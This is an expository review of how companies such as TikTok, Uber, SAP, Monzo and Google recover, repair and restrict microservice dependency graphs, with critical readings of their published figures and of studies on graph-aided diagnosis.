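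The bookshop was tiny, and the results apply only to the workload that was running. The method is also invasive, so Brown and colleagues suggested using it during installation or scheduled downtime, or on a backup system. A later paper, *Dependency analysis in distributed systems using fault injection*, proposed using deliberate faults as the disturbance.

An experiment of this kind doesn't identify direct calls, so engineers also need a trace or a network record to recover the service dependency graph. If they disable Ledger, orders fail at Payments, Checkout and Web, although only Payments calls Ledger. If they disable Email, customers see no failure, although another service calls Email.

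### How a request loses its context at a queue

TikTok and Douyin use experiments to repair their traces. Backstitch, built by Dang and colleagues, looks for places where a service passes on work without the request's context.

Traces often break at a queue inside a single service. Suppose Checkout puts each payment job in an in-memory queue so that it can answer the customer at once. A worker in the same program takes the job out and calls Payments. Like the message to Email, the job has no trace ID, so the call to Payments starts a new trace. Dang and colleagues name this symptom a "root-like call" because it looks like the start of unrelated work.

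The edge from Checkout to Payments, unlike the one from Checkout to Email, would probably survive because Checkout and Payments both appear in the new trace. However, the link between the payment and the order that came through Web would be lost. Backstitch starts from monitoring data that already names the calling service, the called service and the method, so it mainly repairs the call graphs of requests and adds less to the list of edges.

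Faults often occur far from their symptoms. Dang and colleagues measured 123 broken calls and found that 80.5% were at least eight levels deep in the graph. In 20 cases that engineers repaired by hand, the median repair took 90 minutes, not counting review and release.

### Whether 673 services really had a break

In a snapshot taken on 28 July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) had breaks. Dang and colleagues found the candidates by searching call measurements for root-like calls. On some services they also ran a small experiment, attaching a test label to incoming requests and checking whether it reached the outgoing calls. They do not report how many services the experiment covered.

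A root-like call can be harmless, like Email's scheduled newsletter. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 root-like calls from 73 services and sorted them into four groups.

| What the root-like call turned out to be | Share | Is a link to a request missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Work that no user request caused, or that programmers detached on purpose | 53.3% | No |
| Work for a request that had lost its context | 15.6% | Yes |
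| A mismatch in settings, or in how long the context lasts | 20.2% | Possibly |
| A call by a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service | 10.8% | Unclear, since the sidecar has no identity of its own |

If the 673 services include every service with a root-like call, that count is too high, because only about 170 of the 1,088 labeled calls were clear breaks. But the labels apply to individual calls, so they can't be used directly to correct a count of services.

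The inspected calls average 15 per service. If each had an independent 15.6% chance of being a real break, about 92% of services with 15 such calls would have at least one, and the figure of 673 would be nearly right. But breaks probably cluster, because one faulty queue can affect every call that passes through it. If they clustered as much as possible, the 170 breaks would all fall in about 12 of the 73 services, and the same proportion of 673 would be about 110.

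Dang and colleagues could have narrowed this range by publishing how many of the 73 services had a real break. They also do not explain how they got from candidates to the final 673. The 59.4% is best read as the share of services with the symptom, while the share with a real break is unknown and possibly much smaller.

However, in one kind of mismatch, a request finishes before its follow-up work begins, and an outdated tracing library treats that work as separate. This gap harms a dependency graph built from traces as much as a gap at a queue does. Breaks can also hide other breaks further down the same path, so a single snapshot may miss some.

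### Replaying requests against an idle baseline

Backstitch separates request-driven calls from background work by running the unmodified service in an isolated test environment. It records the root-like calls while the service is idle, then again while sending it the relevant kind of request. Calls that appear only in the second recording probably belong to the requests, while those that also appear in the idle recording probably come from timers, start-up code or maintenance.

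The replay would solve the problem that the traces, static tools and flow logs could not solve for the shop's Email service. The scheduled newsletter would appear in both recordings, while the order confirmations would appear only when the engineers replayed orders.

The comparison can still mislead. If Email contacted the same mail server for newsletters and confirmations, that call would appear in both recordings, and only a rise in its rate would reveal the link to orders. An hourly job that started during the replay could look like part of a request. A short replay may also miss rare calls, such as a fraud check. Dang and colleagues therefore combine the replay with source code, which can show the path to the call and whether someone deliberately detached the work.

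### The repair loop

A language-model agent, a program in which the model chooses and uses tools, reads that source code. It traces backward from the suspicious call through the service and its libraries to the last point that still had the context, then proposes a change at the handoff where the context was lost.

Copying the context everywhere would cause new faults. If a service retries a failed payment an hour later, the retry should keep its link to the order but not the original two-second deadline, which would cancel it immediately. Batched work has no single context to copy. Backstitch uses repair patterns that engineers have approved, and it leaves a case unchanged when the evidence supports none of them.

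After the change, Backstitch deploys the new version to the test environment and replays the same requests. The repair passes only if the call still happens, the ordinary tests succeed, the root-like symptom is gone, and no unrelated work has picked up the request's context. The code's owners then review the repair and decide whether to release it.

Casper and TraceWeaver, by contrast, reconstruct links afterwards. This can correct the dependency graph, but TikTok's services also use the context while they run, for example to prioritize requests. Dang and colleagues argue that only repairing the running program helps with such uses.

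The test of the agent used 78 broken calls in 14 services that engineers had already repaired. OpenAI's Codex, using the GPT-5.4 model, edited the right place for 6 of the 78 when it worked alone and for all 78 when it worked within Backstitch. When Backstitch lacked the source code of the libraries that the services used, the agent edited the right place for 55. Without the repair patterns, it still edited the right place for all 78, but at least 39 of its repairs were clearly wrong.

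The test was easier than real use because Dang and colleagues told the agent which calls were broken. They also don't report whether any repair patterns came from these 14 services. If some did, the results would be too favourable.

### What changed in 112 days

From 28 April to 18 August 2026, Dang and colleagues measured calls behind 27 important functions, such as logging in and playing a video, in one region. By the end, these calls involved 2,587 services and 26,136 distinct combinations of calling service, called service and method. The share of combinations with a break fell from 20.12% to 8.55%, excluding calls that engineers had marked as harmless.

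A team could lower this rate by marking more calls as harmless, but the published percentages suggest that this didn't happen. Excluded calls went from about 3,050 to about 2,950, while breaks fell from 4,947 to 2,235.

Averaged over four weeks at each end of the period, the rate fell from 20.45% to 13.16%, a reduction of about a third. Between the first and last days, it fell by more than half. If the rate was still falling steadily, the last day better reflects the final level, but the rate can also be unusually low on a single day. Backstitch did not cause all of the fall, because engineers were also making repairs by hand, and services and traffic were changing. Dang and colleagues therefore offer the series as background and not as an estimate of the system's effect.

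They also followed 240 repaired calls in 16 services. The break rate was 90.46% in the two weeks before release and 4.69% from the second week after it. A large fall was almost guaranteed, because they selected these calls from repairs that production records had already confirmed. The timing of the fall is more informative, because the rate dropped from 79.92% on the day before release to 16.46% on the day of release. The calls continued at nearly the same frequency, so the breaks did not disappear merely because the calls stopped.

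The repairs Backstitch made without an engineer supervising each step give a better estimate of its success rate. Of the 280 with a known result after release, 192 (68.6%) worked.

Most of the 240 repairs may not have added a link to any request. Thirty days after release, 236 of the repaired calls were still visible, but only 82 continued a request. The rest seem to be mostly scheduled or self-started work, which a repair can label correctly but should not link to a customer's request.

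Dang and colleagues also searched the services behind TikTok's main video feed six times for breaks, each time excluding services that earlier searches had listed. They found 586, 637, 414, 157, 51 and 37 services, and present the decline as a sign that the backlog was shrinking. But because of the exclusions, the numbers had to fall eventually even if no repair worked. The total of 1,882 is larger than the 1,528 services visible in that part of the system on 18 August, presumably because some had left in the meantime.

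### Why Uber needed to find fail-close edges

Uber ran its experiments to find out which services could go down without harming customers. Its system runs in two regions, and each used to have enough machines to handle all the traffic if the other failed, so the machines were only about 20% busy on average. One region had to take over all the traffic at a busy time for less than 20 hours a year.

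Bansal and colleagues describe a plan to run less critical services on the spare machines and shut those services down when a region fails. The plan is safe only if the critical services can work without the less critical ones. Uber has about 6,000 services, which it sorts into tiers by importance.

In one week of 2025, Uber's services made about 62 trillion calls, of which 32 trillion went from a more critical tier to a less critical one. About 24 trillion of these downward calls went to non-production services, such as test versions that receive copies of real traffic. The other 8 trillion, about 13% of all calls, went to less critical services in production. These counts don't show how many of the calls were fail-close.

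Uber's run-time tool watches live traffic and classifies a dependency as fail-close if one endpoint consistently returns errors when another fails. This doesn't disrupt the system, but Uber has to wait for failures to happen. If the shop's Fraud service failed once in 1,000 calls, it would fail about once every 20 days, and a consistent pattern would take months to appear. A network fault that affected two services at once could also make one look dependent on the other.

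Uber's static tool reads Go and Java code and follows each possible error through the service. If Payments passes an error from Fraud on to Checkout, the tool can find that path before the error occurs. Uber built it later, and it found problems on rarely used paths that the run-time tool had missed.

| Caller → called service | Found at run time | Found by static analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay up throughout → may stop for up to an hour | 1,120 | 337 |
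| Moves elsewhere without interruption → may stop for up to an hour | 1,757 | 777 |
| Any → non-production, stopped until the region recovers | 164 | – |
| Total | 3,041 | 1,114 |

The total of 4,155 includes only violations of Uber's plan. It excludes fail-close edges between two critical services, because both stay up. Uber removed some violations without changing the caller's code by moving about 200 called services into a more critical class. Other teams changed the error handling or redesigned their services.

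### What the two counts leave out

The table does not show how many violations both tools found. The two columns add up to the total, so the 1,114 probably includes only violations that the run-time tool had not already found. If so, the number that the static tool could have found alone is unknown.

That missing number affects the estimate of how many violations remain undiscovered. If the static tool would also have found 2,000 of the run-time tool's 3,041 violations, the capture-recapture formula, used to estimate animal populations from two catches, would give 3,041 × 3,114 / 2,000, or about 4,700 violations, with some 600 undiscovered. If it would have found only 500, the estimate would be 3,041 × 1,614 / 500, or about 9,800, with more than 5,600 undiscovered. The published counts are consistent with either case.

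Even a reported overlap would need careful interpretation. Teams may have fixed many violations before the static tool existed, so it could not have found them. Both tools could also miss the same violations, such as a rare call in a language other than Go or Java.

### Blocking services on purpose

Uber then tested whether critical services could work without the less critical ones. It gradually blocked traffic to the less critical services, from 0% to 100%, while monitoring errors and response times. By early 2026 it had run about 43 such drills and full rehearsals of a regional failure in production, and more than 70 in a separate test environment. The production drills exposed problems that earlier tests had missed, such as slower driver responses at certain airports.

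A smaller version of this test runs whenever a team releases a critical service. The new version first handles 2% of a region's traffic. For five minutes, Uber blocks its calls to all the services that a regional failure would shut down, and cancels the release if the new version's measurements get worse. Uber checked about 8,000 releases a week with this release gate and found three new fail-close dependencies in 45 days, or roughly one per 17,000 releases.

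Bansal and colleagues credit the low number to the static tool, which developers run before this test. That is plausible, but a five-minute test would also miss rare calls. If 2% of the shop's 50 daily fraud checks passed through the new version, it would make one check a day, with about a 0.35% chance of that check falling within a given five minutes. The three findings do not show how many dangerous releases passed.

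Uber also tests through its mobile apps. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model operates the apps while another program makes chosen services appear to fail. Starting in early 2024, it ran more than 180,000 tests and found 23 weaknesses. In about 70% of them, a less critical service harmed an essential function, and 12 of the 23 could stop customers from requesting a trip or ordering food. Two crashed the app, which tests of the services alone would not have revealed.

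Marcano and colleagues calculate that testing 61 functions in 50 cities with 7 kinds of fault would take more than 20,000 test cases. The language model saves engineers from writing a script for each one, but it cannot run every combination of failing services.

These tests also rely on context propagation. To protect customers, Uber attaches the fault instructions to each test request, and services pass them along with the request. If a service dropped the instructions at a queue, the way TikTok's services drop trace context, everything after the queue would work normally and the test could pass when it should fail. The drills avoid this weakness because they block all traffic to a service.

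The most realistic test came on 26 January 2026, when Uber moved traffic out of one region for about 17 hours. It shut down the less critical services, and the average availability of core trip functions in its top 100 cities stayed at 99.97%. This is strong evidence that Uber had removed the fail-close edges that mattered most. But many of the stopped services were soon running again on other machines, so the critical services had to run without them only briefly. A fault affecting one trip in 100,000 would also have been too small to see in the average.

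### Evidence from the operators themselves

Engineers at the companies that own the systems wrote these papers. They also built the tools, decided what counted as a break or a violation, and measured the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without access to the same services. In slides for their conference talk, Bansal and colleagues report zero production incidents from fail-close dependencies in 2025, but they do not define an incident or give a number for earlier years.

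Their access also makes the evidence valuable, since no outside researcher could block thousands of services at a working company. They report some facts that don't flatter them. Bansal and colleagues write that Uber's dependency graph is "not always well understood", that cleaning it up would take years, and that certifying fail-open behaviour across thousands of services remains an unsolved problem. Marcano and colleagues add that, before they automated the diagnosis of failed tests, fewer than 10 or 15 engineers at Uber, senior staff with more than four years at the company, knew the graph well enough to do it.

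## Whether a correct graph helps people understand a system

The few engineers who could diagnose Uber's failed tests knew something their colleagues had not learned from the company's recorded map of calls. Engineers can have a correct graph of a system and still not understand it, and several studies measure how much such a graph helps.

### An experiment with 24 students

The most direct evidence on whether such a graph helps people comes from Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. They gave 24 master's students in Hamburg six questions about the security of a small Java microservice application. A dataflow diagram resembles a service dependency graph, with services, databases and outside parties as nodes. The study's diagrams also had notes on ports, technologies and security features, and each item linked to the code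 that proved it existed.

The students worked in two 90-minute sessions a week apart, on a different application each time. One group had the source code and a short written description, while the other also had the diagram and the links. The groups swapped conditions in the second week.

| Question | Maximum | Average without diagram | Average with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port number of the gateway | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
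| Library behind the gateway | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Which services does one service connect to? | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Are those connections encrypted? | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Do all business services check authorization? | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Which service handles authorization? | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Total | 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |

*The first row follows from the totals and the other rows.*

The students' total score was 41% higher with the diagram. If the diagram made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about once in 400 repetitions (p = 0.0025). The researchers used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although the same students produced both sets of scores. A test for paired scores would fit better, but it would probably also show a difference.

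Almost half of the gain came from the third question, the only one on which the improvement was statistically significant by itself. It is also the question that a plain graph answers most directly. In the first application, however, the right answer consisted of an ordinary call to another service, a registration with the service registry and a registration with a tracing server. A map without infrastructure, like the cleaned-up network map of the shop, would have shown only the call to the other service.

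The diagram did not make the students faster. By their own records, they took 35 minutes with it and 34 without. It also did not help them point to the code that supported their answers. They scored 2.71 out of 9 on this with the diagram and 3.08 without, a difference well within chance. Students who used the links for most questions gave much better evidence than those who did not, but the students chose whether to use the links, so those who did may have been more careful.

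The encryption question shows a risk of relying on diagrams. The correct answer was "no" for every connection, but the diagrams had no symbol for "not encrypted", so students had to infer it from a missing note. That works when the diagram is complete, but in a diagram recovered by a tool, a missing note could also mean that the tool overlooked the encryption. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest problem still open, because a diagram would have to show that someone had looked for a feature and not found it.

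The students had little experience reading Java and had worked for 1.1 years on average. The diagram helped most where the code required knowledge of particular Java frameworks, so experienced engineers might gain less. Earlier experiments with UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, had mixed results. Some found that diagrams improved understanding or led to more correct code changes, but one family of experiments found no benefit. The proposed explanation was that the diagrams were made during planning and had little connection to the finished code.

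### What SAP's staff could decide with a map

The students answered questions that the researchers had chosen. By contrast, *Visually Analyzing Company-wide Software Service Dependencies* describes what people at SAP, the German business-software company, wanted from a map of hundreds of services. SAP's teams already declared each service's dependencies in a central database, but the existing tool was designed for looking at one service at a time. A small team built a drawing of all the services that places connected ones close together and unconnected ones in an outer ring.

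The first version showed two large clusters, one for SAP's older cloud environment and one for its newer ones. Services without a recorded environment appeared in gray, which exposed missing data. Colleagues from another team then asked which services still relied on ones that SAP planned to retire, and which parts of the company owned them. The second version let them filter both ends of an edge, reverse its direction, see when a service's status had changed, and export the results for a report.

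This let them pick out services that were due for retirement and had few or no remaining users. The case study does not report how many people used the map, how long such questions had taken to answer before, or whether any decision turned out to be wrong. People who built the tool also wrote the assessment. The colleagues came back with more detailed questions, which is better evidence that they found the map useful than the paper's claim of "substantial impact".

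The map showed declared dependencies, so using it to decide which services to retire is risky. If the shop kept such a database and the Payments team had forgotten to list Fraud as a dependency, Fraud would appear in the outer ring and look safe to switch off.

### Diagnosing faults with and without a graph

In *No Free Lunch* (2021), an industry survey, 28 of 51 practitioners reported using logs to locate faults and 20 reported using monitoring tools. One described the effort of looking through several platforms. A graph could at least suggest which service's logs to open first. Most recent tests of that idea use programs instead of people. Researchers deliberately break one service of a test application, and a program ranks the services by how likely each is to be the cause. Top-1 accuracy is the share of faults for which the program ranks the faulty service first.

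*GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GALA+, a group of language-model agents, on 90 faults in each of two applications. GALA+ had a top-1 accuracy of 74.44% on the application with 17 services and 73.33% on the one with 69. Without the module that scores services from traces and the dependency graph, accuracy fell to 35.56% on the smaller application but only to 68.89% on the larger.

That module combines three scores. One measures how uneven a service's response times are, and another estimates how much delay the service adds itself. Only the third, centrality, depends purely on the shape of the graph:

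centrality = PageRank × (1 + number of callers) / (1 + number of services called)

PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, is high for nodes that many important nodes point to. In the shop, the fraction is 2 for Ledger, which has one caller and calls nothing, and 2/3 for Checkout, which has one caller and calls two services. The score therefore favours services at the end of a chain, which is often where faults that spread to callers start.

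When the module worked alone, both centrality and the response-time score improved its accuracy, but the response-time score helped more. Removing centrality lowered accuracy from 51.14% to 44.32% on the smaller application and from 50.00% to 26.14% on the larger. Removing the response-time score, which needs no graph, lowered it to 18.18% and 9.09%.

The whole module mattered less on the larger application because the other source of suspected causes worked well there. A method that uses only measurements such as processor use ranked the right service first in 66.67% of cases on the larger application and 14.44% on the smaller one, where it repeatedly misidentified a database as the cause. Having a graph also did not guarantee good results. A rival system that searched the same kind of graph, with measurements and logs attached, ranked the right service first in 21.35% of cases on the larger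 application and 7.78% on the smaller one.

Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, isolated the graph's effect more cleanly by training two models that differed only in whether they could use data from a service's neighbours when scoring that service. The study measured the share of faults for which the service at fault was among the top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. The model with the graph achieved 0.867, and the one without it achieved 0.862. A simpler model without a graph achieved 0.864, and none of these differences was distinguishable from chance.

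This result is weak evidence about call graphs, because the edges joined services whose measurements moved together or that shared a machine. The benchmark was also too easy, because its creators had broken only five services per application. A program that memorized those five and ignored all measurements had the faulty service among its first five guesses 99.7% of the time. A simple rule that chose the service with the most abnormal measurements scored 0.797, and a graph isn't needed to find faults that are obvious at their source.

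The graph should matter more when the faulty service stops reporting and the only evidence comes from its neighbours. In Buljić's simulation of this case, the model without information about neighbours scored 0.104 and the one given data on which services shared a machine scored 0.000, so both were close to useless.

Some reported gains from graphs may have other causes. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, audited their own agent, which explores a graph of services, machines and alerts. Its F1 for naming the cause was 0.95, up from 0.68 in an earlier version. When they removed hints about particular kinds of fault from its instructions, F1 fell to 0.70, although the agent still had the graph. The remaining gain came mainly from cases in which the injected fault was itself a node in the graph, so the agent could find the answer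 there.

Graphs may help weaker readers more than stronger ones. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) studies language models that judge why a team of AI agents failed. A description of which agents communicate with which helped a small model more than it helped OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4. The paper's explanation is that a judge without the description has to work out the structure before it can look for the fault. The same may apply to the Hamburg students, who gained the most in the areas they knew least about.

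The largest reported difference is in repairing systems rather than diagnosing them. In *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, Shaikh (2026) had language models try to fix security weaknesses in a test system of 36 deployed programs. A fix counted only if it removed the weakness and left the program's calls working. For 25 weaknesses, the models' success rate rose from 11.1% to 78.0% when they received facts about the running system. The extra facts made no difference for six other weaknesses, which served as a control.

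Shaikh chose the 25 because a correct fix needed a fact available only from the running system, so a low score without such facts was almost inevitable. The 78.0% is more informative because it shows that the models could usually apply what they received. But they received more than a call graph, including port numbers and the names of stored passwords that each program may read, so it is unclear how much the calls alone contributed.

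### What a correct edge leaves out

Suppose Payments starts sending amounts to Ledger in cents, and Ledger reads them as euros. Every call succeeds, all five edges of the shop's graph stay the same, and the accounts are wrong by a factor of 100. An engineer can see from the graph which two teams to ask, but the graph doesn't record what passes between their services.

A correct service graph omits the conditions written in the code, such as what triggers a fraud check and whether Payments refuses an order when Fraud fails. *PRAXIS* (2025) describes a diagnosis system that therefore uses two graphs. A language model follows the service graph to a suspect service, then follows a graph of the dependencies inside that service's program to the faulty code or setting.

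One edge can also stand for very different calls. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. One endpoint of a service handled 680,000 requests a second and another handled 1,600. When 90% of the second endpoint's requests failed, more than 99% of the service's requests still succeeded, because the failures made up only about 0.2% of its traffic. An engineer looking at services instead of endpoints would have seen nothing wrong.

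On 300 real failures, the researchers' system had a top-1 accuracy of 0.88 with a graph of endpoints and 0.64 with a graph of services. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the coarser edges, because the service-graph version also passed every downstream service to the next stage instead of discarding unlikely candidates.

Finally, a graph does not explain why services are connected as they are. At SAP, a few services in a newer environment were more closely connected to the old environment than to the rest of their own. The graph revealed this, but the explanation came from the release records, which showed that SAP had already marked those services for retirement.

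### From small applications to thousands of services

A patient reader can check a diagram of a dozen services against the code, but this is impossible in a large system. People therefore need the graph more in a large system, but they also find it harder to use. At Alibaba's average of about 8.4 calls per service, an engineer following calls outward from a failing service would reach about 70 services at the second step and nearly 600 at the third, if no paths overlapped. Overlap reduces these numbers, but even a correct graph would leave many services to check.

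Kuaishou has the same problem in practice. It has more than 200,000 microservices, partly because it counts different versions and regional copies separately. The path from the alert to the cause included more than ten services in 56.7% of cases on a graph of services, and in 36.3% on a graph of endpoints. In extreme cases, a single failure can involve more than 10,000 services. SAP's users relied on filters even with only hundreds of services.

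This makes it hard to apply the student experiment's results to a large company. The students had one diagram of the whole application, and for the third question they had to find one service in it. An engineer at Kuaishou must first decide which part of the graph to look at. Jiang and colleagues report that their system, which makes that choice automatically, cut average diagnosis time by 77.3% in production. That figure covers the whole system, including its agents and its memory of past failures, so how much the graph contributed is unknown.

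## Rules that restrict which service may call which

A company can decide which edges it will permit and then block, or at least report, every other call, rather than only recovering the edges that teams have already created. Google's paper *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* distinguishes tracking dependencies from controlling them. Tracking reveals a bad dependency only after a program starts using it, whereas a control can reject the call the first time a developer tries it.

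### Uber's domains and layers

Uber's Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture, which Gluck described in 2020, replaces thousands of individual choices with a few general rules. Uber groups services into domains, each with one logical role, such as calculating fares or matching riders with drivers. Gluck sets no size for a domain. Some contain tens of services and some only one. Uber's maps organization had 80 services in three domains.

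Each domain belongs to one of five layers, and layers may depend only on the layers beneath them.

| Layer, from top to bottom | What its services do |
|---|---|
| Edge | Expose Uber's services safely to the outside world |
| Presentation | Support features of a particular mobile app or website |
| Product | Serve one line of business, for example by handling ride requests from several apps |
| Business | Serve all lines of business, for example by managing accounts |
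| Infrastructure | Provide what any engineering company needs, such as storage and networking |

A failure in a lower layer affects more services, because more services depend on it. Uber expects functionality to move to lower layers over time, as features built for one product become useful to others.

Services in other domains call a domain through its gateway, a single service that hides the ones behind it. A team can therefore replace a service behind the gateway without asking its callers to change their code. Uber rewrote two of its largest platforms behind gateways in the year before Gluck's article, and hundreds of services that depended on them did not have to migrate.

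Extensions let one team add to another team's domain without editing its code. When a driver goes online, for example, Uber runs safety and compliance checks that belong to different teams. Each team registers its check, and the platform runs all the checks and refuses the driver if any of them fails. Teams can also attach their own data to a request, and the platform stores that data or passes it along without interpreting it.

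A rough calculation suggests that gateway rules restrict the graph much more than layer rules do. Suppose 2,200 services are spread evenly over 70 domains and five layers. Without rules, there are about 4.8 million possible pairs of caller and called service. Allowing calls only to lower layers leaves 40% of them, or 1.9 million. Allowing calls only to other domains' gateways and to services in the caller's own domain leaves about 219,000, and applying both rules leaves about 129,000. That is still about seven times the 18,500 edges that Uber would have at Alibaba's average number of calls per service.

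By July 2020, Uber had sorted its 2,200 services into 70 domains and implemented about half of them. Gluck reports that platforms cut the time to add a feature by 25–50%, and that one team cut an integration from three days to three hours. These are early results from willing adopters. Gluck doesn't report how many calls broke the layer rule or describe any mechanism for blocking them. He compares the work to trimming a hedge and recommends "quiet nudges", so the rules seem to have been conventions that teams adopted gradually.

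In 2026, Bansal and colleagues described Uber's graph as "tangled", but their paper doesn't evaluate the domain rules, so it doesn't show whether the layers failed. Its tiers rank services by importance, not by how general they are, so a call from a vital ride-request service to a less important account service moves down a tier while obeying the layer rule. The graph might have been worse without domains, or the rules might have had little effect. Uber does not appear to have published a later evaluation that would settle this.

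The 2026 paper describes a narrower rule that Uber enforces, which bans fail-close dependencies that would break its emergency plan. When Uber finds a violation, it leaves the call in place and exempts the less critical service from the shutdown until the caller's team fixes the problem. This makes the emergency plan safer without removing any edge from the graph.

### How Monzo isolated 1,500 services

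Monzo, a British app-based bank, gave each of its services a list of the others it could call. Previously, any of its 1,500 services could call any other, so an intruder who took over the service managing pictures for customers' savings pots could have tried to reach the money. In a November 2019 post, Monzo's security team explained that the picture service had no reason to contact one that moves money.

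Monzo's team started with the ledger, the service that holds customers' balances. It wrote a tool called rpcmap, which searched the bank's code for anything that looked like a call to another service. Engineers checked the resulting list of the ledger's callers by hand, then loaded it into Kubernetes, the system that runs Monzo's services. Kubernetes can block connections from any service not on the list.

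Monzo read the code instead of watching traffic because some calls are rare. InfoQ (2019) quotes the engineer Jack Kleeman, who pointed out that "a bank can have yearly processes" and that Monzo did not have tests for every path through its code.

The trial worked for one service but exposed problems with extending it to others. Many teams didn't want to review every new caller, and few engineers were used to editing Kubernetes files. Keeping the list with the called service also made it dangerous to undo a release. Suppose the shop's engineers add Payments to Ledger's list on Monday, then find a bug on Tuesday and restore last week's version of Ledger. This also restores the old list, so Ledger rejects calls from Payments and payments stop.

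Monzo therefore moved each permission to the caller. In the shop, the folder with Payments' code would contain a small file named after Ledger, and the release system would turn that file into a label on Payments that Ledger's network rule accepts. The tool checked these files whenever an engineer submitted code, and a person reviewed them. The ledger's owners could ask to review any new file that mentioned their service, even in another team's folder.

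To find mistakes without cutting off customers, the team also added a rule that ran last. It logged any traffic the other rules had not allowed and let it through, so the log showed what enforcement would have blocked.

When Monzo applied the lists to its test environment, the record included calls that rpcmap had missed. Engineers usually fixed these by adding a special code comment naming the called service. They manually dealt with the few services not written in Go, Monzo's main programming language. Within a couple of days, no legitimate calls were being flagged, and Monzo began blocking undeclared calls in the test environment. It went through the same steps in production until the count of disallowed calls reached zero. Monzo didn't publish how many calls rpcmap had missed. That number would have helped show how well static analysis works on a system about a hundred times larger than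 any of the 17 applications that Schneider and colleagues used.

When the post appeared, Monzo was still letting undeclared calls through in production and sending alerts about them. It planned to wait a month before blocking them, in case some rare path was still missing from the lists. A month has only about an 8% chance of including a process that runs once a year, but a yearly call would break only if the code search had missed it too.

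The finished lists had more than 9,300 connections, or about six called services per caller. That is 0.4% of the 2.2 million possible pairs.

### What the lists cost to maintain

Two and a half years later, Monzo (2022) had more than 2,000 services, and a new one could not call any other by default. The company wrote that the security overhead was no higher than in 2019, because its release system worked out the valid network paths by analysing the code. This is the security team's own assessment, without figures, and it may not include the time other engineers spend on reviews and corrections.

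If the release system automatically permits whatever calls it finds in approved code, the list stays current but no longer records a separate design decision. It would still stop an intruder's program from opening a new connection, but it would not stop a team from adding an unwise dependency that its reviewers overlooked. The 2022 post does not explain whether each new connection was still reviewed separately.

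Fully manual lists would be difficult to maintain because of the number of changes. Pfajfar (2026), in *Building for reliability*, reports that Monzo has 3,000 services and 300 releases a day. If one release in ten added or removed a call, somebody would have to consider 30 changes to the lists every day.

### Controls inside the program

Monzo enforces its lists in the network, whereas Google put the check in the code that makes the call. Google's engineers also considered a firewall or proxy, which can block undeclared calls, but a silently dropped request may look to the caller like a failure of the called service. They considered a separate permission service too, but it would delay each new connection, and every program would depend on it. Checking in the calling code worked best for them because all of Google's programs used the same RPC mechanism.

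They kept the list with the caller, as Monzo did, mainly for reliability. When a service fails, the services that depend on it are affected, but losing one caller is unlikely to affect the service it called.

Each Google program loads its list when it starts. If the file is corrupt, the program can make any call until somebody repairs the file. This prevents a damaged list from causing an outage, but it leaves the program unrestricted in the meantime. An intruder who controlled the program could probably also avoid the check, which runs inside it. Google's version therefore protects mainly against mistakes, while Monzo's could also restrict malicious code.

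Google's and Monzo's lists describe edges differently. Google's lists name the remote call but not the machines that answer it, so they cannot stop a production program from sending a real order to a test copy of Ledger. The sample network rule in Monzo's 2019 post names the called service but not the operation, so a service allowed to read a balance from Ledger could also use it to move money, unless Ledger or another control blocked the request. Monzo's *Humans who can RPC* (2022) counts more than 6,000 remote calls across about 2,000 services and describes a separate set of permissions for employees, who sometimes make these calls directly.

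Google's engineers added rules about groups of servers to cover cases the lists could not. In their layered model, a server may call others in its own layer or below, but never above. In their isolated model, servers in one group may not call servers in another, which separates test systems from production or one region from another. A company can combine these models, but if one model assigned a server to Tokyo and another to London, the server would have no permitted calls.

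The layered model also helps a company restart its systems after a disaster, because engineers can start the layers from the bottom up. The model doesn't prevent all cycles, since two services in the same layer can still depend on each other. Google addressed this by dividing layers into sublayers, which a single team could often do without consulting others.

GitHub uses a list of forbidden destinations instead of permitted ones. It stores its own code on its own site, so a repair script that downloads something from GitHub will fail during the outage it is meant to fix. Teams used to look for such dependencies by reading their scripts, but often found them only during an incident.

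GitHub could not block its own site on the affected machines because they also serve customers, so it used eBPF to apply the restriction only to the deployment script. After a six-month rollout, the tool now reports which command tried to contact a forbidden address. The method works well for preventing a few known dangers, but it doesn't limit the dependency graph as a whole, because a script may still contact any address that has not been forbidden.

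### What an enforced list guarantees

When a company blocks every undeclared call, its list of declared calls should contain every direct connection that can occur. Monzo calls this "provable information" and writes that its list of the ledger's callers is exhaustive. The argument is strong when undeclared calls are blocked but weaker when they only trigger alerts, because a month without alerts shows only that no undeclared call happened that month. That is the same kind of evidence as a traffic record.

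Monzo's monitoring services need to contact almost everything, so the company gave them access through rules for whole groups of services instead of one file per connection. If the ledger belonged to such a group, an engineer searching for files that mention the ledger would miss the services that monitor it.

A list of permitted calls can also be much larger than the graph of actual calls. The shop's code search would permit Checkout → Tax for as long as the dead code remained. Monzo's special comments could leave an unused permission if engineers removed a call but forgot the comment. Permission to contact the internet can be broader still. Monzo's *Controlling outbound traffic from Kubernetes* describes a label that let a service reach every public address on the HTTPS port. By 2022, Monzo was permitting outside destinations by name.

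Traffic records can put an upper limit on how much larger the list is than the real graph. Accurate records contain only edges that exist, and an enforced list contains every direct edge that can exist, so the real graph lies between them. For example, if Monzo had seen traffic on 8,800 of its 9,300 permitted connections over a year, only 500 would have remained uncertain. Monzo has not published such a comparison.

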